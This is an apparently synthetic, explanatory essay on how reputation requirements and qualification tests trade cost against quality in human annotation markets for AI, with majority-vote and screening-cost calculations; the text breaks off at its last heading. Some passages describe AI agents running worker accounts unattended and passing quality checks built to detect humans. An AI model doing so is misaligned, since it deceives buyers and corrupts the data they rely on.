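# Gated markets for human annotation: how reputation requirements and qualification tests trade cost against quality

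## What buyers of human annotation cannot see

Human annotation is paid human judgment that a buyer uses as data. A worker labels a photograph, picks the better of two chatbot answers or writes the answer a chatbot should have given, and a developer uses the result to train or evaluate an AI system. Academic researchers also buy annotation, mostly as responses to surveys and experiments. Buyers and workers rarely meet and instead deal through a platform, which is a marketplace or company that holds the workers' accounts. Buyers often offer a task only to accounts that have passed a test, built up a good record or been vetted. Any such condition is a gate. Gates cost money, and buyers accept this cost because they can tell very little from an answer alone about how it was produced.

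### What the money buys

Human workers become involved fairly late in training a language model. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that the model first learns from a vast body of unlabelled text. In supervised fine-tuning, workers then supply examples of good responses, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback follows, with workers comparing or ranking several responses to the same prompt. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the first model until its responses score well with the second. A careless comparison therefore does more damage than one bad example would, because it distorts the scoring used to train the first model.

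Expert grading is newer and more expensive. Software can check whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so developers pay professionals to write down what makes one good. Josh Dzieza described the work in a feature reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* (roughly, "You may be the next target"). Workers on one project wrote a prompt, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist, called a rubric, of what made the response ideal. Each task took several hours. Other workers grade the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers.

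Buyers use two more products, human baselines and survey responses, for checking rather than training. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as a model, and without one, a model's score of 70 percent is hard to interpret. Researchers use survey responses to learn what people believe or how they behave. Both products measure the people themselves.

### From the developer to the worker

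Open marketplaces are the oldest kind of platform, and Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. Buyers, whom Amazon calls requesters, post small tasks at a fixed price, and workers choose which ones to do. *The Economics of Crowdsourcing*, an older paper, describes tasks that take seconds or minutes and pay pennies, done by workers whom the buyer knows only as a string of letters and numbers. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, traces the quality problem to crowds whose skills and motives are unknown or vary widely.

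Screened panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch recruit and check participants, then sell access to them, largely to researchers. Expert vendors such as Scale AI (through its platform Outlier), Surge AI and Mercor run the whole project. They find the lawyers or programmers, manage them, review their work and deliver finished data to the developer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports top rates of $150 an hour or more. Ordinary work pays far less, even at the same companies. Dzieza found that Mercor paid thousands of workers $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos, then closed the project and offered them the same job at $16.

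Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, or some $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), so most of the network is not doing paid work on any given day. Model developers supplied about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and contractors received roughly two thirds of revenue, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* from a financial document obtained by The Information. On those figures, a developer spends about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a worker. The other 50 cents has to cover recruiting, screening, review and the vendor's profit.

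Each link in the chain also hides information from workers and buyers. Katya, one of the workers in Dzieza's feature, answered an advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor's website and an interview with an AI. She then joined a project whose managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and workers she did not know reviewed her work. Privacy International notes that some Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. The developer, in turn, receives files that several strangers have handled, and most of what it knows about those strangers comes from the vendor selling the files.

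### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of markets like this, where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is used cars. Suppose that quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. Cutting the price does not help, because owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them and the average falls again, until no cars are sold.

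Giberson (2011) reported that Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University who used and studied Mechanical Turk, had applied the argument to that marketplace. Buyers there had no reputation system that let them tell careful workers from careless ones. If they paid a price that reflected average effort, it would be too low to keep the careful workers, and average effort would fall as those workers left.

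Suppose a careful comparison is worth $4 to the buyer and a careless one is worth nothing. Careful workers want at least $3 per comparison, while careless workers will accept 30 cents. If half the answers are careful, the average answer is worth $2. No sensible buyer pays more than that, so the careful workers leave. If 80 percent are careful, the average is worth $3.20, and the buyer can pay enough to keep them. The threshold is 75 percent, where the average answer is worth exactly $3. The lemons argument therefore doesn't rule out every annotation market, but a modest rise in the share of careless workers can drive out all the careful ones. Akerlof counted this loss among the costs of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheated buyer loses directly.

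In Akerlof's model a higher price brings better cars onto the market, but Kingsley, Gray and Suri's *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* cites research in which higher pay on Mechanical Turk did not produce better work. A likely reason is that workers, unlike cars, can change the quality of what they provide. A flat raise goes to careless and careful workers alike and gives neither group a reason to change. If that is right, a buyer cannot solve the lemons problem by paying more unless the extra money depends on some information about the work.

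### Four things a buyer wants to know

Buyers of human annotation cannot see whether a worker has the skill to answer correctly, made an honest effort on a given item, or is the person the platform verified. They also cannot see whether the answer contains any human judgment.

In economics, the first two problems are adverse selection, which results from hidden ability, and moral hazard, which results from hidden conduct. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), on markets in which AI agents sell their labour, treats ability and conduct as two separate variables, neither of which the client can observe. Akerlof's used-car model of adverse selection has little to offer on the other two problems, because an account, unlike a car, can change hands after it passes inspection without the buyer knowing, or can be left to run with no person behind it.

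A comparison task might ask an annotator to choose between two chatbot answers to a user who wants to know whether it is all right to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a blood thinner. Answer A says briefly that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the user should talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. Answer B is longer and friendlier, suggests a dose and recommends taking it with food. Answer A is better, but the buyer, who asked for a pharmacist, sees only which answer the account chose.

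| What happened | Choice | Skill | Honest effort | Verified person | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist reads both answers and weighs them | A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pharmacist glances at the first lines and clicks | A | Yes | No | Yes | Barely |
| A worker with no medical training, wrongly admitted, reads both closely | B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pharmacist's sister, also a pharmacist, uses the account | A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
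| The pharmacist asks a chatbot and goes along with its reasons | A | Yes | Some | Yes | Some |
| An AI agent runs the account unattended | A | Not the worker's | No | No | No |

The answer is right in five of the six cases, so a buyer who checks only correctness will accept those five and reject a worker who tried hard. Over many items, the buyer would notice the pharmacist who only glances, because some of the answers would be wrong. The buyer might never detect the sister, or the AI agent if it is good enough at pharmacy.

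The last two rows describe AI assistance and full delegation, which differ in how a buyer might detect them and in how much evidence there is that they happen. A pharmacist who consults a chatbot is using AI assistance, and the answer may still reflect some of the pharmacist's own judgment. If an AI agent completes the task by itself, that is full delegation, and the answer reflects no human judgment. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes a similar distinction between partial mediation and full delegation.

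The absence of AI doesn't guarantee much about quality either. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor who had trained models for several AI companies described choosing between responses at random, or picking the worst one on purpose. Those answers came from a human but were useless or worse. Deliberately picking the worst response even takes some skill, so buyers need honest effort and not simply time spent.

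### Why a correct answer can still be a defect

For some purchases, a right answer from the AI agent in the table would be good enough. For example, a buyer who wants an accurate transcript of a recording, and can check it, has little reason to care who or what typed it.

Most annotation for AI is a different kind of purchase, because the buyer wants a second opinion on a model. Suppose a model and a careful person each mislabel 5 in 100 yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 9.5 items in 100, which a reviewer can check, and both will be wrong on about one item in 400. If the person instead copies the model's answers, the person's labels are just as accurate, but there are no disagreements to review. All 5 errors in 100 then go through with a human's apparent agreement, twenty times as many unnoticed errors as before. A worker who consults a different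 chatbot does less harm, but how much less depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, which the buyer will not know.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) illustrates why buyers want independent human judgment. The study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to label sentences by whether they cited prediction-market odds. Two people then independently coded 303 items without seeing the model's labels. The first annotator confirmed 98.7 percent of the sentences the model had flagged as citing odds, and the second confirmed 97.7 percent. If both had secretly asked Claude for the answers, agreement would probably have been even higher, but it would have been worthless as a check on the model's labels.

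Human baselines have the same problem. If the experts in the comparison group use a chatbot, a result showing that the model matches the experts may only show that it matches a chatbot. In surveys, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, even modest AI contamination can shift measured public opinion and reduce the share of extreme answers. The same paper allows that people who think with the help of AI may be the right people to measure in some studies, provided that the researcher has said whose thinking the study is about.

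For training data, vendors and journalists usually give another reason, which is that models trained on AI-generated text can get steadily worse (model collapse). That concern is about AI text in bulk, and we can infer little from it about how a handful of AI-written answers would affect a large batch. The simpler objection is that a developer who wants a model's comparison of two answers can get it directly from the model for far less than a pharmacist's hourly rate.

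### The gates

Akerlof expected institutions to grow up around uncertain quality, and named guarantees, brand names and professional licences among them. Annotation has its own versions.

A qualification test makes workers complete tasks with known or judged answers before any paid work, and it mainly measures skill. An approval-rate threshold admits only accounts whose past submissions buyers have mostly accepted and paid for, so it reflects both skill and effort, as earlier buyers judged them. A vetted pool limits the task to workers the platform or the buyer has already screened, often by several methods. An identity check, such as the background check that Mercor required of Katya, ties the account to a real person on the day of the check.

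None of these gates can show whether an answer reflects human judgment, because they all screen workers before the answer exists. For that, vendors rely on rules and on watching people work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes any expert it confirms has used one.

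## How much more a reliable annotator is worth

A buyer can hire workers without a gate and ask several of them the same question, so that their errors partly cancel. A label from a better worker is therefore worth at most the price of the ordinary labels needed to match its accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, the buyer can calculate that price if workers make mistakes independently.

### Buying accuracy with extra labels

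Suppose every worker answers correctly with probability p on every item. The buyer collects an odd number of labels, n, and goes with the majority. The majority is right whenever more than half of the labels are, which happens with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k workers out of n. For three labels the sum comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Three workers who are each 85 percent accurate therefore reach the right answer 93.9 percent of the time.

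It takes 13 labels from workers who are 70 percent accurate to reach 93.8 percent accuracy, compared with three from workers who are 85 percent accurate. A label from the better worker, who makes half as many mistakes, is therefore worth about 4.3 times as much. A buyer who pays 10 cents for a 70 percent label could pay up to 43 cents for an 85 percent one and be no worse off.

A worker who guesses at random adds nothing to a vote, so a worker's value depends on how far their accuracy, p, is above 50 percent. Each label moves the tally towards the right answer by 2p − 1 on average. After n labels the expected lead is n(2p − 1), while the random scatter around it grows only as the square root of n. To keep the lead equally safe with weaker workers, n has to grow as 1/(2p − 1)². By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(1/ε)/(2p − 1)² labels are enough to keep the error rate below ε. Karger, Oh and Shah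 (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved a similar result for pools of unequal workers. If q is the average of (2p − 1)² across the pool, the labels needed per item grow as (1/q) × ln(1/ε). For the worst mix of workers with a given q, no method of assigning items and combining answers can beat this by more than a constant factor.

For 85 and 70 percent workers, (2p − 1)² is 0.49 and 0.16, a ratio of 3.1. That figure is too low because the inequality is looser for good workers than for weak ones. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, derived the exact rate at which errors fall as labels accumulate. When all workers are equally accurate, the error rate of a majority vote shrinks roughly as e^(−nI), where I = −ln(2√(p(1 − p))). This equals −½ ln(1 − (2p − 1)²), which is close to ½(2p − 1)² for workers barely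 better than chance but grows faster as accuracy rises. I is 0.337 at 85 percent and 0.087 at 70 percent, so the true large-sample ratio is about 3.9. The ratio is slightly higher for small panels.

| Labels at 85% accuracy | Majority correct | Labels at 70% for about the same result | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% | 13 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 97.3% | 21 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29 | 4.1 |
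| Very many | Near 100% | | 3.9 |

By the same formula, if a label from a worker who is 70 percent accurate is worth $1, a label from a 60 percent accurate worker is worth roughly 23 cents, one from a 90 percent accurate worker $5.90, and one from a 95 percent accurate worker $9.50. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent adds more value than raising it from 70 to 80 percent.

### Knowing who the good workers are

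In real pools, accuracy varies between workers. Karger and colleagues use a simple model in which some workers are always right and the rest answer at random. If the pool is split evenly between the two, average accuracy is 75 percent, and a majority vote does no better than it would with a uniform crowd of that accuracy. A buyer who knew which workers were always right would need only one label per item, from any of them.

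Some of that knowledge is available without a gate. Karger and colleagues compare each worker's answers with everyone else's across many items, then give more weight to workers who tend to agree with the emerging consensus. In their model, halving the share of good workers doubles the number of labels this method needs but quadruples the number majority voting needs. The method works only if each worker labels enough items to reveal a pattern. In a trial on Mechanical Turk, 28 workers judged which of two colours was closer to a third, and the weighted method began to beat majority voting at about eight labels per item. The pool's q was about 0.175, the value it would have if every worker were 71 percent accurate, so the 70 percent worker is a reasonable model of an open marketplace.

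With weighting, the buyer pays the random clickers before finding out who they are, so knowing workers' reliability beforehand is worth more. Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems*, simulated 100 yes-or-no items and 300 workers, of whom 30 had an error rate of 10 percent, 120 had an error rate of 20 percent and 150 guessed. A buyer who knew each worker's group needed about four workers per item to get the error rate down to 1 percent, close to the five that the majority formula gives. A buyer who assigned items blindly needed more than 20. The 30 best workers could take 20 items each, enough for six labels per item, so the informed buyer hardly needed anyone else, though on a much larger job the best workers would have run out.

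The simulation also tested reputations that were only roughly accurate. In the harshest version, the group with a 10 percent average error rate contained four perfect workers for every one who guessed. Assigning work by group still gave better results than assigning it without regard to reputation. But when the buyer combined the answers as if every worker matched the group average, the results were worse than when the buyer inferred each worker's reliability from the answers. A rough reputation is therefore a good guide for choosing workers, but less useful for deciding how much to trust their answers. This is encouraging for gates, which only have to choose workers, as long as the record describes the person now using the account.

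A buyer who can estimate each worker's quality can also use it to set their pay. Wang, Ipeirotis and Provost (2017), in *Cost-effective quality assurance in crowd labeling*, propose a measure called worker value, which is the monetary value of each of a worker's labels in meeting the buyer's quality target. Unlike raw accuracy, it accounts for how serious different mistakes are, since approving a dangerous answer about drugs is worse than rejecting a safe one. It also ignores errors that the buyer can correct. A worker who is reliably wrong 85 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 85 percent of the time, because the buyer can flip the answers. So if the buyer had noticed, the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst response would have done less harm by doing it every time than by mixing it with random choices.

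### The cost of screening

Finding good workers costs money before they label anything. Let t be the cost of testing one candidate, a the share of candidates who pass and start work, and N the number of labels each worker provides. The buyer pays for 1/a tests on average to get one worker, so screening adds t/(aN) to the price of a label. With a $5 test, a 10 percent pass rate and 100 labels per worker, each worker costs $50 to find, and screening adds 50 cents a label.

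An added cost that would be trivial for a pharmacist's answer would be prohibitive for a 10-cent label. Suppose open-market workers are 70 percent accurate and cost 10 cents a label, while the gate admits workers who are 85 percent accurate and cost 15 cents. Thirteen open-market labels cost $1.30 per item. The cost of three gated labels depends almost entirely on how long the admitted workers stay.

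| Labels per admitted worker | Screening cost per label | Three gated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2.50 | $7.95 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $1.95 |
| 200 | $0.25 | $1.20 |
| 1,000 | $0.05 | $0.60 |

The gate pays for itself after about 177 labels per worker. If pay were ten times higher both with and without the gate, and the test still cost $5, the gate would pay for itself after 18 labels. A strict gate can therefore be worthwhile on a much shorter job when the work is expensive, although a test of expert skill will usually cost more than $5.

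These savings apply only to the labelling bill. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) point out that when labels are cheap, preparing the items can cost considerably more than labelling them. If each item costs $2 to prepare, cutting its labelling cost from $1.30 to 60 cents reduces the total by only about a fifth, even though the labelling bill falls by more than half.

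Turnover weakens the case for gating because N counts the labels workers actually deliver, which may be far fewer than the buyer planned. For example, in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) paid Mechanical Turk workers 6 cents per abstract to highlight disease names in medical papers. Of the 346 people who took the qualification test, 145 passed and annotated at least one abstract. Each of those 145 received 30 cents for completing a short survey and four training abstracts. The published costs include nothing for the test, so candidates apparently took it unpaid.

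Workers completed about 61 abstracts each on average, so the 30 cents for training added half a cent per abstract, or 8 percent of the pay. The added cost was less than a third of a cent for the 23 workers who completed more than 100 abstracts each, but at least 3 cents, or half the pay, for the 65 who completed ten or fewer.

Short projects have the same problem even if nobody quits. Suppose a buyer has 50 items and wants three labels on each, which requires at least three workers because nobody can label the same item twice. At the 10 percent pass rate, finding three workers takes about 30 tests and costs $150, or $1 per label, while 13 open labels on every item would cost $65 in total. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) likewise conclude in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that quality methods that take substantial time and effort to set up do not suit one-time jobs.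 A platform that screens workers once and rents them out to many buyers can spread the cost over far more labels, which is much of the economic case for vetted pools.

These calculations all assume that workers who pass the test keep working at the same standard. Karger and colleagues warn that entrance exams raise the cost of a task without guaranteeing that workers will try hard after qualifying. If a worker who is 85 percent accurate eases off to 70 percent once admitted, the buyer has paid for screening but gets only the accuracy of the open market.

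### When workers share the same mistakes

The majority formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. This assumption can fail badly when workers use chatbots. If five workers are each 85 percent accurate and work independently, their majority is right 97.3 percent of the time. If three of them instead paste answers from the same model, which is also 85 percent accurate, their shared answer always wins the vote, so accuracy falls to 85 percent. The buyer still pays for five labels but gets more than five times as many errors. If only two of the five paste, accuracy is 93.9 percent, the same as with three independent labels.

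Buying more labels from the same pool may not help if some workers paste a model's answers. When the model is wrong, only the independent workers can outvote its answer, and some of them will be wrong too. In a large vote, they succeed only if the share of workers who paste is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the independent workers' accuracy. This threshold is 41 percent when they are 85 percent accurate and 29 percent when they are 70 percent accurate. Above it, more labels make the model's mistakes more likely to win. Open pools of weaker workers are therefore more vulnerable at any given rate of pasting.

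Weighting workers by how often they match the consensus can make results worse. Workers who paste answers from the same model agree with each other, so this method will tend to rate them as the most reliable in the pool.

Combining answers from workers who paste from different chatbots helps less than one might hope, because the chatbots often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question already had labels from 100 people, and the study treated the majority label as correct. It converts k voters into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about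 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models can never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9 percent of those. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers were worth 3.5 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation but doesn't make the errors independent.

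In both studies the models answered directly, so the results fit workers who paste an answer unchanged, or accounts that an AI agent runs alone, better than workers who ask a chatbot and sometimes overrule it. Workers who sometimes overrule the chatbot fall somewhere between a copy and an independent vote, and neither study measured where. People are not perfectly independent either, since they read the same confusing instructions and struggle with the same hard items. In the disease-highlighting project, a combined score for completeness and precision (1 is perfect) rose from 0.78 with one worker per abstract to 0.87 with about eight, then stopped rising. Good and colleagues had given workers simpler rules than those used by the experts who made the answer key, and adding more votes would not correct a shared misreading of what counts as a disease.

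### Work that a vote cannot settle

For some expert questions, no break-even ratio exists, because the formulas work only if the typical worker is right more than half the time. If people without medical training prefer the longer, friendlier answer about ibuprofen and warfarin, and only 40 percent of them choose correctly, a majority vote of 13 will be right 23 percent of the time. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that majority voting can fail when only a handful of highly accurate workers know the answer. In such a case, no number of lay labels can replace one pharmacist's, and the pharmacist is worth hiring at any price up to the value of a correct answer to the buyer.

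Buyers can't use majority voting for open-ended writing, because three workers asked for the ideal reply to a prompt will write three different replies, which can't be averaged either. Extra drafts help if somebody can recognise the best one. If 30 percent of drafts are good and a reviewer always spots a good one, ordering three gives the buyer at least one good draft 66 percent of the time. But the buyer also has to pay the reviewer, and Wang and colleagues observe that verifying work often takes as much effort as doing it.

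On other questions, careful people disagree. Karger and colleagues introduce their model with the task of deciding which images are suitable for children, and they give every image one correct label, though parents may disagree about what it is. Kohli's human data contain questions on which 100 annotators split almost evenly between three answers, and the study cites earlier research showing that such disagreement is systematic rather than noise. If 60 percent of users prefer one chatbot answer and 40 percent the other, following the formula means treating a typical annotator as 60 percent accurate and buying more votes until the minority disappears. More labels are still useful here because they measure the 60/40 split more precisely, but a gate that admits only workers who side with the majority would distort it.

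## What a qualification test measures

A buyer who sets a qualification test must decide what the questions cover, how many there are, how many workers must get right, whether workers who fail may retake it, whether to pay workers for taking it, and how long a pass stays valid.

What a qualification test covers depends on what worries the buyer. In the disease-highlighting project, Good and colleagues asked true-or-false questions about the highlighting rules, so their test measured whether workers had understood the instructions. Other buyers use a sample of the real work, which comes closer to measuring skill. Prolific's participants take part in many different studies, so it has no single skill to test. Its onboarding survey checks for speeding, low-effort answers and misuse of AI, and the company says 55 percent of the people it invites off its waiting list pass onboarding.

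### Pass marks and mistakes

If a test has ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the chance that a worker of accuracy p passes is the sum of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k) for k from 8 to 10, the same kind of sum as for a majority vote. A worker who is 85 percent accurate passes 82 percent of the time, and one who is 60 percent accurate passes 17 percent of the time. If the candidates are an even mix of the two, about 83 percent of those admitted are the more accurate workers.

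The table shows what happens when the buyer changes the test's pass mark or length. The last column gives the results if half of the weaker workers use an AI that always passes.

| Pass mark | 85% workers who pass | 60% workers who pass | Better workers among those admitted | The same, with AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 95% | 38% | 71% | 58% |
| 8 of 10 | 82% | 17% | 83% | 58% |
| 9 of 10 | 54% | 5% | 92% | 51% |
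| 16 of 20 | 83% | 5% | 94% | 61% |

If nobody uses AI, adding questions to the test works better than raising the pass mark. Raising the mark from eight to nine out of ten turns away almost half of the good workers. Requiring 16 out of 20 keeps out about as many weak workers as requiring nine out of ten, and turns away hardly any more good workers than requiring eight out of ten. The quality of those who pass also depends on the mix of candidates. If only one candidate in ten is good, 65 percent of the people who pass the eight-out-of-ten test will be weak.

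Retakes help weak candidates most. With a pass mark of eight out of ten and three attempts, each with new questions, 99 percent of the better workers eventually pass, but so do 42 percent of the weaker ones. That may not matter if the test is only meant to catch people who aren't reading. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) reports an economics experiment on Mechanical Turk that gave participants three attempts at an entry quiz with two sums and a consistency check.

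AI use reverses the usual advice about pass marks, because weaker workers who use the AI pass at any mark, while a higher mark excludes more of the good workers who answer for themselves. If the buyer required ten out of ten, only 28 percent of admitted workers would be good ones.

The figure of one half is only an illustration. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) found ChatGPT assistance in about 1 percent of submissions on one research platform. Those were paid studies, though, and workers may be more tempted to use ChatGPT on a test that gives them access to months of work.

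It is more realistic to assume that the AI passes. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, autonomous AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that the company's researchers had given the same survey to AI agents and 5,200 people. The agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every quality measure. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game* (2026), which reports an online experiment, describes its comprehension test as "a major barrier for autonomous bots". That may be true of simple scripts, but full delegation to an AI agent could probably get past many tests. This evidence doesn't show how many workers attempt it.

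### A hard test for easy work

The obvious qualification test is a sample of the job itself. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito et al., 2020) examined whether that is the best choice, using images of cattle from farm cameras. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like fetal membrane was visible near a cow's rear. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of how many cows were visible and how much of them the image showed.

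The easy test had ten images and a pass mark of eight, and the hard test had seven images and a pass mark of five. The researchers tried each test with each task. They also hired unscreened workers and workers with the Masters badge, which Amazon awards by criteria it has not made clear. Three workers labelled every image, and a vote weighted by each worker's estimated ability determined the final label.

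| Screening | Accuracy on easy task | Accuracy on hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

Workers who had passed the hard test did best on both tasks, even though the easy test matched the easy task exactly. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests partly measured something general, such as diligence. Another, more mundane explanation is that the hard test is harder to pass by luck. Someone guessing at random passes the easy yes-or-no test about 5 percent of the time and the hard test, which has five possible answers per image, about 0.5 percent of the time.

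The groups were small, so one or two unusually careful or careless people could have shifted the result. For example, 16 people who had passed the hard test did the entire easy task between them, averaging 375 labels each.

Each test also improved accuracy on the task it was not designed for, so a buyer with several similar jobs may be able to spread the cost of one test across them. Both tasks involved looking at cows, so it is unclear how similar the jobs have to be. The Masters badge did not transfer as well. Its holders came second on the easy task but did worse than unscreened workers on the hard one.

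### Twelve workers out of 200

Strict screening can leave a buyer with very few people. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge machine-written summaries. They began with 200 people in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. After some training, candidates read three documents and answered six yes-or-no questions about a summary of each, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it captured the most important information. An instruction in the last document told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Despite their records, 62 of the 200 failed that check.

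Another 112 followed the instruction but made two or more mistakes on the questions, which left 26. Many of the 112 may have been decent workers, since someone who is 85 percent accurate makes at least two mistakes on 18 yes-or-no questions 78 percent of the time.

The 26 then moved to an endurance stage, where they scored 40 summaries in ten batches of about five minutes each. Seven never started and seven stopped partway. The 12 who finished joined the list of approved workers, and eight of those completed the real job, a set of 30 summary comparisons, within a week.

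Those eight agreed with each other far more than 276 unscreened workers did. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for the unscreened workers, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. This doesn't show that the screened workers were accurate, however. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell whether the screening had found accurate workers. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', so a worker who secretly pasted in its answers might have looked like the best judge in the group.

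The screening cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. The test cost $280 and the endurance stage cost $234, including $119 in Amazon fees. If the buyer had needed only this one job, screening would have added more than $2 to the cost of each of the 240 comparisons that the eight finishers completed.

Good and colleagues divided their budget very differently. They spent $530.10 of their $573.60 on annotation and $43.50 on the survey and practice abstracts. They also set a pass mark of 80 percent, which they called fairly lenient.

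They relied more on training. After each of the four practice abstracts, workers saw what they had missed and what they had wrongly highlighted. In earlier trials, this feedback had produced better work than instructions alone. Training makes sense for a task whose rules a newcomer can learn in a few minutes, but it won't give a layperson a pharmacist's expertise.

### Screening with a real study

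For surveys and experiments, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a baseline study, then inviting to the main study only the participants who gave high-quality responses. The paper compared responses from online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory, and found high data quality on some online platforms but not on others. The laboratory and AI groups are also useful for judging a check, which is too strict if attentive people in a laboratory fail it and can't show that a human is present if AI agents pass it.

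The checks available for a baseline study mostly test how participants behave. A researcher can ask participants to type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video, record whether they typed or pasted an open answer, and look for several submissions from the same device. Someone who passes these checks was probably a real person who was paying attention that day. They may still not know which answer about ibuprofen and warfarin is better, so a buyer of expert annotation would need to add questions on the subject.

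Using a baseline study means paying everyone who takes part, including those who don't get an invitation, but the cost per person can be low. The recruitment survey in *How to Disrupt a Market* paid 50 cents and took a median of about 3.6 minutes, or roughly $8.40 an hour. It also included a decision with real money at stake, and participants received the proceeds only if they came back for the main experiment. This gave people who qualified a reason to return, which helps because many of them otherwise drop out.

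### Who pays for the test

Candidates bear much of the cost of an unpaid test. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, objects to screening questions at the start of a task because workers who fail them are not paid for their time. In one of Kummerfeld's experiments, 216 people completed a task marking every mention of two entities in a document. Another 657 opened it and gave up without pay, some after getting part of it right.

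Kummerfeld's best-known estimate concerns a different gate, a minimum number of approved tasks. Based on workers' Reddit posts, it puts the time needed to reach 5,000 approvals, a common requirement, at about 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. The median wage on Mechanical Turk was $2.54 an hour, so a newcomer earning that would make roughly $900 less over the period than at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The estimate is rough because it comes from a few threads in which people reported anything from a month to a year.

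A test takes far less of each person's time, but most of the total time can come from people who never get the work. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their test, or about $2 an hour, so the 200 candidates spent around 100 hours in total competing for what turned out to be 12 places. At the federal minimum wage, the test would have cost $1,015 instead of $280, and each approved worker would have cost about $104 instead of $43.

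Buyers also have selfish reasons to pay for tests. A pharmacist with other work available gives up more by spending half an hour on an unpaid test than someone who can finish it in two minutes with a chatbot, so unpaid tests may discourage the people the buyer most wants. Payment attracts some candidates who only want the fee. But Zhang and colleagues paid even the 62 people who failed the attention check, which cost about $87 including Amazon's fees, or 17 percent of the screening budget.

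Kummerfeld favours a short first task with few or no entry requirements, followed by the full task for workers who did well. Celebi and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, though Kummerfeld's main concern was fairness to workers.

### Leaked answers and the author's taste

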